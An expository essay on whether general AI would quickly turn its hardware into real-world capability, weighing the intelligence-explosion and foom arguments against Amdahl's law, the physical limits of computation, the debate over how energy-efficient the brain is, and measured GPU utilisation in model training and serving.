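# Limits on how well AI systems can use their hardware, and whether general intelligence brings fast real-world progress

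## The argument from general intelligence to fast progress

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at almost all of that work. Much of the worry about catastrophic risk from such systems concerns pace: how soon an AGI would have real-world capability, meaning the power to bring about chosen results outside the computer within a stated time. One common line of reasoning gives the answer "very soon", and it gets there by way of the waste in present-day computing. Reduced to premises, it goes like this:

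1. Present systems get far less from their hardware than is possible.
2. A generally intelligent system would find and use most of that unused capacity quickly.
3. Faster and better thinking makes science and engineering proportionally faster.

Therefore a first AGI would soon have overwhelming real-world capability.

An opposite argument starts from the laboratory instead of the computer:

1. Science and engineering need experiments, equipment, materials and time as well as thought.
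2. A project cannot finish before its slowest indispensable part does.
3. More intelligence does little to speed up those other parts.

Therefore intelligence is not what holds progress back, and fast capability is impossible.

### Where the two arguments came from

The argument for fast progress comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good reasoned that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a still better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) pointed out that this argument assumes more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He called this assumption the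 proportionality thesis. If each generation's gain is instead only half the last one (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), improvement levels off, and with those figures the total gain stays below 22 per cent.

The premises about hardware became prominent in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated them in a long series of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky wrote that the world already had "incredibly fast computers we don't know how to use for thinking", so getting AI right might make the speed of high-grade thought jump all at once. Earlier in the debate, Hanson had raised the case of Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s as part of a plan to make tools that would help make better tools. The team never became radically productive, even at improving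 its own tools. Hanson argued that this was because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. Bostrom came close to stating premise 3 outright in *Superintelligence* (2009), where he wrote that human brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation.

The opposite argument comes from several sources. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to Bostrom's later book, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that faster thought soon ends up waiting for slower processes. The Biologist's *AI won’t fix a broken system* attributes the problem to how science works as an institution, including its preference for quick results. Gwern describes and rejects a mathematical version, which holds that some problems are so hard to compute that a superhuman AI would face the same limit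 as everyone else.

Most serious positions lie between these two arguments. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) described a "fizzle", in which extra thinking brings ever smaller returns, an "explosion", and an "intelligence combustion" between them, which he attributed roughly to Hanson. In a combustion, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy until it doubles in size every month to every year. At recent growth rates a doubling takes more than twenty years, so even Hanson, the gradualist in the 2008 debate, was predicting very fast growth by ordinary standards.

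### Three meanings of "efficiency"

People who call computers inefficient, as in Premise 1 of the argument for fast progress, may mean any of three gaps. It matters which one they mean, because software can close only two of them.

One gap lies between the physical limit and the chip's rated speed, which is the most arithmetic it could theoretically do per second, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). This gap is large. For instance, real chips give off far more heat than the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit must release. Software can't narrow the gap, because that requires designing a new chip and building a plant to make it, which is the kind of engineering project premise 3 is about. Chalmers remarks that human processing is probably nowhere near the physical limits. This is relevant to what a long succession of machines might reach, but we can infer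 very little from it about a first AGI running on existing chips.

Another gap is between a chip's rated speed and the speed it achieves. Engineers measure this as utilisation, the useful arithmetic done divided by the most the chip could do in the same time. Utilisation cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a program at 25 per cent can double its efficiency twice "and then you are done", as a commenter wrote under *Why AI may not foom*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

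The algorithm in use may also fall short of the best one in algorithmic efficiency, or how little computation a method needs to reach a given result. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, illustrates this in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate a pocket calculator, transistor by transistor, while the simulated calculator multiplies them. Both programs could reach full processor utilisation, but the simulation is slower by orders of magnitude. Byrnes later added a real example. A perfectly faithful emulator of the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, strained a 3-gigahertz PC, whereas less faithful emulators had run well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

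For premises 1 and 2, unused capacity is the gap between what a system gets out of its hardware and what a better design would get out of the same hardware. It is the product of the utilisation gap and the algorithm gap. If a chip runs at 40 per cent utilisation and its algorithm does ten times the necessary arithmetic, a perfect redesign would gain a factor of 25.

Nobody knows how large the algorithm gap is for general intelligence, and estimates differ widely. Yudkowsky, whom Byrnes quotes, thinks a superintelligence could probably fit human-equivalent thought onto a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes doubts it because the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory and processing live video alone would require more than its clock speed. Byrnes gives a 75 per cent chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 would be enough, after a few years of work on making the algorithm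 more efficient.

Even the extreme estimate supports premise 2 less than it seems to. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky guessed that human ingenuity might eventually get AGI running on a home computer from 1995, but he did not know whether getting close would take a hundred years or a thousand. His guess implies an enormous amount of unused capacity, but not a quick way to reach it. A defender can reply that an AGI would do those centuries of work at machine speed. Perhaps it would, but "machine speed" can mean several things.

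### Faster, better or more numerous

In his later book, Bostrom distinguishes three ways for a system to outdo human minds, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, another instalment of the reading guide. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is good at work that divides into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all.

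One of these advantages cannot always substitute for another. The computer scientist Toby Walsh argued that speed alone does not bring more intelligence, using the example of a fast-thinking dog. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that a dog might learn to play decent chess with thousands of years of training, but conceded that this is speculation until someone tries it on a simulated dog. Yudkowsky made a similar point about numbers in the 2008 debate, saying that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human, and that a thousand scientists who have read a field's papers between them are not like one mind that has read them all. Hanson's Engelbart case suggests instead that the size of the community is what matters. But a large population of AGI copies could itself be such a community, so the case is a stronger argument against a lone genius than against a million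 of them.

Engineers distinguish latency, the time one task takes from start to finish, from throughput, the number of tasks finished per hour or year. Adding a second identical machine doubles throughput but does not change latency. A thousand copies of a chemist could plan a thousand syntheses at once, but a twelve-step synthesis in which each step needs the product of the one before would take no less time.

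People have argued at cross purposes by confusing latency, which is how quickly one step can follow another, with throughput, which is how much computation is done per second. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky compared a 2-gigahertz processor with neurons that fire about a hundred times a second, a ratio of twenty million. A commenter objected that the brain is massively parallel and put its computational power at about 10^15 or more. Both figures can be right, because the ratio concerns latency and the commenter's figure concerns throughput. Neither gives how fast an AGI would think, because that depends on how many sequential steps a thought requires and how much arithmetic each step takes.

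The definition of real-world capability includes a deadline, so latency usually matters most. Extra copies of an AI system help meet a deadline only to the extent that the work can be divided among them.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineering provides the standard way to estimate how much a whole project gains when one part of it gets faster. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued against machines with many processors because about 40 per cent of the instructions in production runs were "housekeeping", which had to run in sequence. A specialised machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. If a fifth of the original work still has to run in sequence, the whole job can go at most five times faster, however many processors share the rest. Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times.

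The paper has no equations, but the formula takes only a few lines. Let a project take one unit of time. A fraction *p* of that time goes on work that can be accelerated, and *s* is the factor by which it gets faster. The accelerated part now takes *p*/*s*. The rest still takes 1 − *p*. Dividing the old time by the new gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows without limit, *p*/*s* vanishes and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*).

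If a ten-year project is 80 per cent thinking, and the thinking becomes a thousand times faster, the eight years of thought shrink to about three days. The other two years remain, so the project takes about two years and three days. In the formula, 1/(0.2 + 0.0008) is 4.98, so the project goes about five times faster. If the thinking were only ten times faster, the project would still go about 3.6 times faster.

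| Share of the time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

The formula counts against premise 3 as it stands, because progress is proportional to speed of thought only if *p* is exactly 1. For any smaller share, the marginal returns to intelligence (how much faster a field progresses when the intelligence applied to it rises a little) fall towards zero as thinking gets faster. But the formula also counts against the opposite argument, that fast progress is impossible. Even if progress can speed up by at most a factor of five, ten years of work could take about two.

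The formula also helps interpret other people's forecasts. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of research in biology and medicine into five to ten, according to MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026). That tenfold speed-up is possible only if the work AI cannot accelerate takes up no more than a tenth of the time this research takes now. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, gets the same factor of ten for pure mathematics by guessing that intellectual labour is 90 per cent of the bottleneck. A bottleneck is an input whose shortage holds back the whole process, however plentiful the others are. Intellectual labour is much more plausible as the bottleneck in mathematics than in medicine.

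The quantity *p* is a share of elapsed time, so if a biologist thinks while the cells grow, faster thinking saves no time, even if the biologist spends many hours thinking. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, writes that if nine-tenths of an algorithm's component processes speed up and the rest do not, the algorithm can become only ten times faster. That is right if the nine-tenths is a share of the running time, but not if it is a count of processes, because one slow process out of ten may take up nearly all the time. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, break research into stages and find that AI helps more with some, such as design, than with others, such as coming up with questions. With several stages, the denominator becomes the sum of each stage's share of the time divided by its own speed-up, and the slow stages dominate it in the same way.

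Amdahl's law also assumes that the task stays the same size. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reports on three engineering simulations run at Sandia National Laboratories on a machine with 1,024 processors. The sequential share was between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent, for which Amdahl's formula predicts a speed-up of between 110 and 200. Gustafson's team got more than 1,000 on all three. They had let the problems grow with the machine, because people who get a bigger computer tend to run a finer simulation, and the sequential part stayed about the same size. An AGI with two years to wait could likewise use that time to think through a far more ambitious design. It would get more done, but it would not reach any fixed goal sooner. The wait will sometimes grow too, since a more ambitious programme in biology will often need more experiments.

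The most important assumption is that thinking can't shorten the rest of the project. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, grants that speeding up one part of a task speeds up the whole by less. Its example is a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. Replacing the horse with a car ten times faster doesn't make the trip ten times faster. By Amdahl's formula, it makes the trip two and a half times faster. The page then argues that this limit is less strict in research, because thinking can replace a test, find a quicker one, or combine several into one. In the ten-year project, with thought a thousand times faster, cutting the two years of waiting to one would raise the overall speed-up to almost tenfold. Making thought a million times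 faster instead would save less than three days.

Much therefore depends on how far thinking can reduce the waiting. The website's historical example is the Human Genome Project, whose scientists kept finding and working on their own bottlenecks. They finished a fifteen-year plan two years early, a speed-up of about 1.15. The timing of the work is more informative than the overall speed-up. They mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with better methods and equipment, after about eleven years in which much of the work had gone into reaching that point.

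## What physics allows a computer to do, and how close the brain comes

Better hardware could close some of the gap between a chip's rated speed and what the laws of physics permit. The size of this gap determines how far an AGI's hardware could improve after the AGI arrived, so it matters to the argument for fast progress. It matters just as much to the opposing argument that the human brain is already close to the physical limit, so a machine that matched it would have little room left to improve.

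### The basic limits

The best-known limit comes from Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, who calculated in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, a warm room, this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Erasure releases heat because it leaves a memory cell that could have held 0 or 1 in a single state, and the laws of motion never merge two distinct states into one. The difference between the two states has to be preserved somewhere else, and it ends up in the random motion of the surrounding molecules, which is heat.

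An operation has to release heat only if it loses information, as Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. The logical operation AND loses some, since an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. NOT loses none, because the input can be worked out from the output, so in principle it need not release any heat. A colder computer has to release less heat for each bit it loses, but refrigerating it uses at least as much energy as the cold saves.

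Energy also limits speed. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least h/(4E) seconds to move into a state fully distinguishable from its current one, where h is Planck's constant. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so a computer can do at most 4E/h operations per second. The bound holds for any design. Dividing the energy equally among a thousand processors makes each a thousand times slower, so the total stays the same. The bound does not specify how much of a machine's energy can go into logic. In an ordinary computer almost none does, because nearly all the energy is in the mass of its atoms.

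Hans Bremermann had earlier proposed a similar limit, now usually quoted as mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram of matter. He treated the whole mass as usable energy and applied Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Critics objected that he had misread the principle. The Margolus–Levitin theorem gives a better-justified limit, which is exactly four times as high for the same mass.

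Physics also limits how much information a computer can store. Jacob Bekenstein showed that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the limit is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Black holes reach this bound, but ordinary matter falls so far short of it that the bound is almost useless to engineers.

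Finally, no signal can travel faster than light. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip for data centres released in 2022, runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles per second. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculate that light travels only 16 centimetres in one of those cycles. In a larger machine, distant parts receive data from one another only after several cycles. This delay limits latency but hardly affects throughput, so a larger machine can still do more work in total.

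### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd combined these limits in a thought experiment about a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its total energy is mc², or about 9 × 10^16 joules. Four times this energy divided by h (6.6 × 10^-34) gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. He estimated its memory from the greatest entropy that this much energy could have in a litre, treating the energy as radiation, and got about 2 × 10^31 bits. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOPs per second. Even if each counts as tens of thousands of elementary operations, Lloyd's computer is about 10^31 times faster.

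Nobody could use the calculation as a design. To use all its energy, the machine would have to turn all its matter into radiation at about 600 million kelvins, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Nobody knows how to control that radiation exactly, as the machine would require. Errors would also have to leave through the surface as heat, which is possible only if fewer than one operation in ten billion goes wrong. Even then, the machine would take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Because each bit could flip about ten billion times while a signal crossed the one-litre machine, it would behave like a vast number of nearly separate computers.

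A less extreme version leaves the atoms intact. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains about 10^25 nuclei, and if each stored a bit and switched 10^15 times a second, the machine would perform 10^40 operations per second. Getting data in and out would still be a problem, because at 10^12 bits per second, reading even 10^23 bits once would take thousands of years.

A computer can run at the quantum speed limit without being powerful, and some real machines already do. When Lloyd was writing, experimental quantum computers that stored bits on atomic nuclei flipped them as fast as the interaction energy allowed, yet they could do only a few hundred operations on fewer than ten bits. The speed limit rises with energy, and these machines put very little energy into their logic, so their limit was low.

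### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could avoid it. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that such a computer could carry out any computation. The machine must be able to run every step backwards. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two. An ordinary AND gate discards its inputs, but the Toffoli gate keeps them, so applying it a second time restores the original three bits.

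A computer that avoids erasing bits accumulates intermediate results, and erasing them later would dissipate the energy it had saved. Bennett's solution was to run the program forwards, copy the answer into blank memory, and then run the program backwards until the working memory returns to its starting state. This roughly doubles the number of steps and requires enough memory for the whole history of the run. The machine also has to move electric charge slowly, because a sudden rush of charge wastes energy as heat. Even then, noise keeps introducing unwanted bits, and removing each one takes at least kT ln 2 of energy.

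Experts disagree about whether reversible computing saves any energy once its overheads are counted. Lloyd reports that engineers have built reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than conventional ones. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) reports that Wolpert, a physicist, thinks the overheads cancel the savings, and that his colleagues in statistical physics consider the idea unworkable. Ho and colleagues leave reversible computing out of their estimates because chips would have to be substantially redesigned to use it.

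### From one bit to one FLOP

An H100 draws up to 700 watts and does at most 989 trillion FLOPs per second on 16-bit numbers. That works out to 7.1 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP at full utilisation, and more at lower utilisation. The full-utilisation figure is about 250 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit.

A FLOP involves far more than one bit, so the ratio overstates the room for improvement. Ho and colleagues start from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in any cycle, so the minimum is about 30 switches. The circuit grows with the square of the number's length, so a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors. The H100 has 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a cycle. Many serve other number formats, but Ho and colleagues think at least a third serve 16-bit operations,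 which is still about ten times as many as the multiplier needs. Much of the excess is control logic.

Making a chip more reliable increases the energy each switch uses. If an energy barrier E protects a bit, the chance that thermal noise flips it is about e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of only kT ln 2, that chance is one half, so the bit is useless. The H100's 80 billion transistors have about 1.5 × 10^20 chances to go wrong every second. A barrier of 60 kT, about 87 times the Landauer limit, would reduce the errors to roughly one in nine days. Conventional chips lose the barrier energy as heat whenever they switch. Drawing on earlier estimates, Ho and colleagues estimate that the best possible chip would use between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules per switch, or about 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit.

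Wires may well use more energy than transistors. To change a wire's voltage, the chip has to charge or discharge it, which takes energy that rises with the wire's length and the square of the voltage. Modern chips contain kilometres of wire. Sending one bit across a chip uses about 6 × 10^-13 joules, nearly as much as a FLOP on the H100. Fetching a bit from main memory uses about eight times as much, so fetching a 16-bit number uses about as much energy as a hundred FLOPs. To be efficient, a chip therefore has to use each number it fetches many times.

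### How much better conventional chips can get

Ho and colleagues combined these energy requirements to estimate the efficiency of the best possible chip of the present kind. They gave each unknown, such as the voltage or the length of wire per transistor, a range of plausible values and drew random combinations from the ranges. The middle of the resulting distribution, converted to 16-bit arithmetic, is 2.9 × 10^14 FLOPs per joule, roughly 200 times the H100's efficiency of about 1.4 × 10^12. The raw comparison with Landauer's limit implies about a million times more room for improvement.

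The estimate has a standard deviation of a factor of five in either direction, so anything from 40-fold to 1,000-fold would be unsurprising. It covers only chips that compute digitally and irreversibly with electric charge and keep memory separate from arithmetic, so a different kind of machine might do better.

The energy efficiency of graphics processors (GPUs, the family of chips that includes the H100) has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, even the central figure, a 200-fold gain, would take about 21 years to reach. That gain would not make computing 200 times cheaper, because the chip costs far more than the electricity it uses. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000.

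### Cannell's argument from the brain

Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, which would leave a great deal of room above human level. Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, a long post on LessWrong, argues that the brain is in fact close to the practical limit, and that this makes a sudden takeoff, meaning a very fast rise from human-level AI to something far more capable, unlikely. In premises, his argument is this:

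1. In any conventional, irreversible computer, reliable bits and the wires that carry them have a minimum energy cost.
2. The brain is a computer of this kind, and for its size it is within about a factor of ten of the minimum.
3. Its circuits and its ways of learning are close to the best available as well.
4. A machine that matches the brain will therefore have used up most of the possible improvement.

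Therefore progress beyond human level will be slower than a sudden takeoff requires.

Cannell supports premise 2 with two calculations. He first estimates that sending a bit along a wire takes at least about 10^-19 joules per nanometre. The brain has about a billion metres of wiring, which carries about ten bits per second on average, so signalling should take at least one watt. He then treats each synapse, the junction between two neurons, as a device that multiplies two numbers to about 8-bit precision. Each multiplication with a noisy analogue signal requires about 100,000 charged particles, which adds between 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain. Cannell puts the brain's actual consumption at about 10 watts.

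Cannell relies mostly on vision to support premise 3. People take between a tenth of a second and a second to recognise what they see. Each processing stage takes about ten milliseconds, so the brain finishes in between a dozen and a hundred steps, and Cannell doubts that any circuit could do it in many fewer.

These limits don't make Cannell a sceptic about AGI. He estimated that if researchers knew the brain's remaining secrets, they could train a brain-sized model and run a thousand copies of it on about a thousand GPUs, within about a month and for about $1 million. But he rejects the scenario that *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell, 2023) defines as a leap from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation in days or hours.

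### Is the brain really near a limit?

Comparing a brain with a chip requires an estimate of how much computation it takes to do what the brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating it. He gave most weight to estimates of the FLOPs per second needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the same tasks, which plausibly range from 10^13 to 10^17. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and puts the probability that more than 10^21 is needed below 10 per cent. Landauer's limit suggests a ceiling of roughly that order, because 20 watts at body temperature is enough for at most about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second.

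The brain is usually estimated to run on about 20 watts, twice Cannell's figure. Dividing 20 watts by Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's FLOP per second gives an energy per FLOP that can be compared with that of the H100 and of the best conventional chip that Ho and colleagues consider likely.

| FLOPs per second needed to match the brain | Energy per FLOP at 20 watts | Brain compared with an H100 | Brain compared with the best conventional chip |
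|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2 × 10^-12 J | 2.8 times worse | 580 times worse |
| 10^15 | 2 × 10^-14 J | 35 times better | 6 times worse |
| 10^17 | 2 × 10^-16 J | 3,500 times better | 17 times better |

Cannell looks right on the middle row, where the best chip would beat the brain by only a factor of six. But the rows differ so much that the comparison is only weak evidence. If 10^13 is enough, the H100 is already more efficient than the brain. Carlsmith also warns that his figures are not estimates of the minimum, because the most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's.

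Other critics disputed the physics. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil, argued that Cannell had confused the laws of thermodynamics with engineering difficulties. Under those laws, a computer has to lose only kT ln 2 when it erases a bit, however reliable the bit has to be, because it could in principle recover the rest of the barrier energy. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers needs only about 0.3 electronvolts, whereas DaemonicSigil puts Cannell's figure for an analogue one at about 6,000.

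Cannell answered that he had always meant conventional computers, the only kind people know how to build, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. The qualification matters because I. J. Good's argument is about machines that are better than people at designing machines, and a limit that holds only for present designs may not hold for the designs such machines produce. The limit is still a reasonable guide to the first few years, when any AGI would run on chips that people had already made.

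The dispute about wires grew out of Gietelink Oldenziel's *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023). In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Byrnes (2023) explained that a transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal on a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise. Chips use the higher voltage for both because it is easy. Energy rises with the square of voltage, so the wires use about half a million times more energy than they need. Byrnes listed several ways around this, including microscopic voltage converters and tiny mechanical switches. He thinks some of them are physically sound but does not expect to see them in commercial chips soon.

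In reply, Cannell regretted calling his limit "fundamental" and described it instead as a trade-off between energy, size and speed. He still thinks it is significant that nerve fibres and copper wires, which are made of completely different materials, use similar amounts of energy to carry a bit over a given distance. Byrnes considers this a coincidence. He can give a specific reason why chips waste energy in their wires, so the similarity is weak evidence of a real barrier.

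Physicists whom Open Philanthropy consulted in 2020 were also divided. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit, and noted that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. According to Open Philanthropy, Wolpert saw the brain's high energy use as a reason to presume that evolution had optimised it heavily. Both may be right, since evolution could have made very good use of proteins and salt water and still be far from what other materials allow.

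### What an efficient brain would imply

Even if Cannell is right that the brain is about as energy-efficient as a conventional computer can be, that doesn't mean machines will struggle to get far beyond it, because energy efficiency may not be what matters. A commenter on Cannell's post compared birds, which travel a long way on few calories, with aeroplanes, which burn cheap fuel and get from New York to London much sooner.

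Brains evolved under tighter limits on energy and cooling than data centres face. Cannell estimates that each copy of an early AGI would use about a kilowatt, 100 times his figure for the brain, and cost about $2,000 a year to power and cool. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site could run a million copies. A commenter on Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) wrote that a superintelligence could simply build "a brain the size of a factory".

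Cannell replied that electricity costs money, that the world's power supply limits how many AGIs can run, and that chip production takes time to expand. He pointed out that in 2023 Nvidia was not yet making a million high-end GPUs a year. These are good reasons to expect the number of AGIs to grow over months and years instead of overnight, but they would apply whether or not the brain was near a physical limit.

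Speed is harder to assess. Chips run about a million times faster than neurons can fire, but Cannell argues that the brain's slowness is part of what makes it efficient. Power rises in proportion to speed, so a brain-like machine running a million times faster would need about 10 megawatts, and in a space the size of a skull it would get far hotter than the surface of the Sun. A data centre could supply that power and spread the machine out to cool it, but signals would then take many cycles to cross the machine, losing some of the speed. Cannell concludes that no superintelligence on ordinary hardware could think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware. Even if this is true, both might think much faster than a person.

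Memory is a more immediate obstacle to speed. Cannell estimates that a single GPU from 2021 can do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the brain's slow pace, but can store less than a thousandth of the network's data. Spreading the network over a thousand GPUs solves the storage problem, but moving all the data to the arithmetic units would then take about 300 kilowatts at 100 steps per second. It therefore makes sense to run a thousand copies at once and let them share each transfer. The natural result on hardware like this is many minds running at moderate speed, which is mainly a gain in throughput.

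Cannell's energy calculations also don't settle the size of the algorithm gap, because they don't show how many operations a task needs. Byrnes suspects that evolution could never have found some good algorithms, because they need long chains of quick steps. In his example, a processor that has only two clock cycles to calculate a sine must look the answer up in an enormous table, but with 200 cycles it can compute the answer using almost no memory. The brain may contain many such tables because neurons are so slow.

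Cannell replied that evolution came close to the optimum wherever he could measure it, and that deep learning, after years of separate trial and error, has arrived at similar solutions. He admits that this part of his case is "softer and less quantitative", but his conclusion depends on it most. Evolution and deep learning could also have reached similar solutions without either finding the best one.

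Machines have already overtaken people in some fields without learning more efficiently. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at the board game Go after about five million games against itself. Cannell estimates that a human professional plays about 40,000 in ten years. The program overtook people despite needing over a hundred times more practice because it could play games so quickly.

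Timing further weakens the argument. Cannell argues against a takeoff lasting days or hours, and nobody can design and manufacture a new generation of chips in that time. Byrnes therefore left better chips off his list of likely causes of a fast takeoff. He listed better code, more training and more hardware of the existing kind, and a limit on energy per operation rules out none of them. Cannell responded that Yudkowsky's scenario does include rapid hardware gains, through molecular nanotechnology invented by an AGI, but said he had separate reasons for thinking this very unlikely in the near future.

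## Why computers run below their rated speed

A first AGI running on existing chips could at best get closer to their rated speed. Most of the large training runs measured in 2025 and 2026 ran at 10% to 40% of the rated speed. Some of the shortfall comes from software, and some from the design of the chips.

### How engineers measure utilisation

AI engineers usually report model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which compares the arithmetic a model needs with the most its chips could do:

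MFU = (FLOPs needed per token × tokens processed per second) / (number of chips × rated FLOPs per second of each chip)

Training a language model takes about six FLOPs per token for every parameter in use. A token is a word or part of a word, and parameters, also called weights, are the numbers the model learns.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes one training run of its language model Beam in unusual detail. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them for any one token, so training takes about 140 billion FLOPs per token. Reflection used 6,144 Nvidia chips, each rated at 2,250 trillion FLOPs per second, and achieved an MFU of 21 per cent in steady running. That works out to about 3,400 tokens per second on each chip.

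When memory is short, training programs often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. MFU excludes this repeated arithmetic, so the chips may be busier than their MFU suggests.

Beam's 21 per cent also leaves out the slow periods after restarts. Including them lowers the average to 18 per cent, which still covers only the time when the chips were training. Reflection separately reports "goodput", the share of the run's total time that went into steps kept in the final model. Goodput was 77 per cent over the 21.9 days of the main training run. Multiplying the two figures suggests that useful training used about 14 per cent of the chips' theoretical capacity over that time. Some of the other 86 per cent was also put to use, since the cluster spent 1.7 of those days on other work.

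Simpler measures can be badly misleading. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) points out that Nvidia's standard monitoring tool can show 100 per cent utilisation when a job is using only one of a chip's 108 processing units. MFU can also be wrong, because it relies on someone correctly working out how many FLOPs the model needs. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job at Nvidia with a reported MFU of 54 per cent. The software had assumed that parts of the model were four times wider than they were, and the corrected figure was 18 per cent.

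### The roofline model

Arithmetic units can work only on data that has reached them. A chip's speed therefore also depends on its memory bandwidth, which is how many bytes per second it can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. The roofline model combines the two limits:

attainable speed = the smaller of (rated arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × FLOPs done per byte moved)

An H100 can do 989 trillion FLOPs per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second. In *MLSYS·IM*, Janapa Reddi (2026) divides the first figure by the second to get a turning point of about 295 FLOPs per byte. A program that does fewer FLOPs per byte than this can't keep the arithmetic units busy, however well it is written.

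Chip designers choose where the turning point falls. According to *GQLA* (2026), the turning point is also about 295 on Nvidia's H800 but only about 31 on a version of the export-restricted H20, which has more memory bandwidth than the H800 and about a seventh of its arithmetic speed. The turning point rose between the A100 and its successor, the H100, so *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that memory now limits a larger share of the work of generating text.

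### Serving one user or many

Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, is answering a single user on one H100. The chip has to read all 70 billion bytes for every token it produces, which takes 0.0209 seconds, so it can produce at most about 48 tokens per second. Each token needs about two FLOPs per parameter, or 140 billion FLOPs. The chip therefore does at most about 6.7 trillion FLOPs per second, which is 0.7 per cent of its rated speed.

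Reading the user's prompt is much more efficient than writing the answer, because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together and use each weight many times. In a similar example from Janapa Reddi, with two-byte weights split across two H100s, the model reads a 512-token prompt at about 7,000 tokens per second and then writes its answer at 48 tokens per second.

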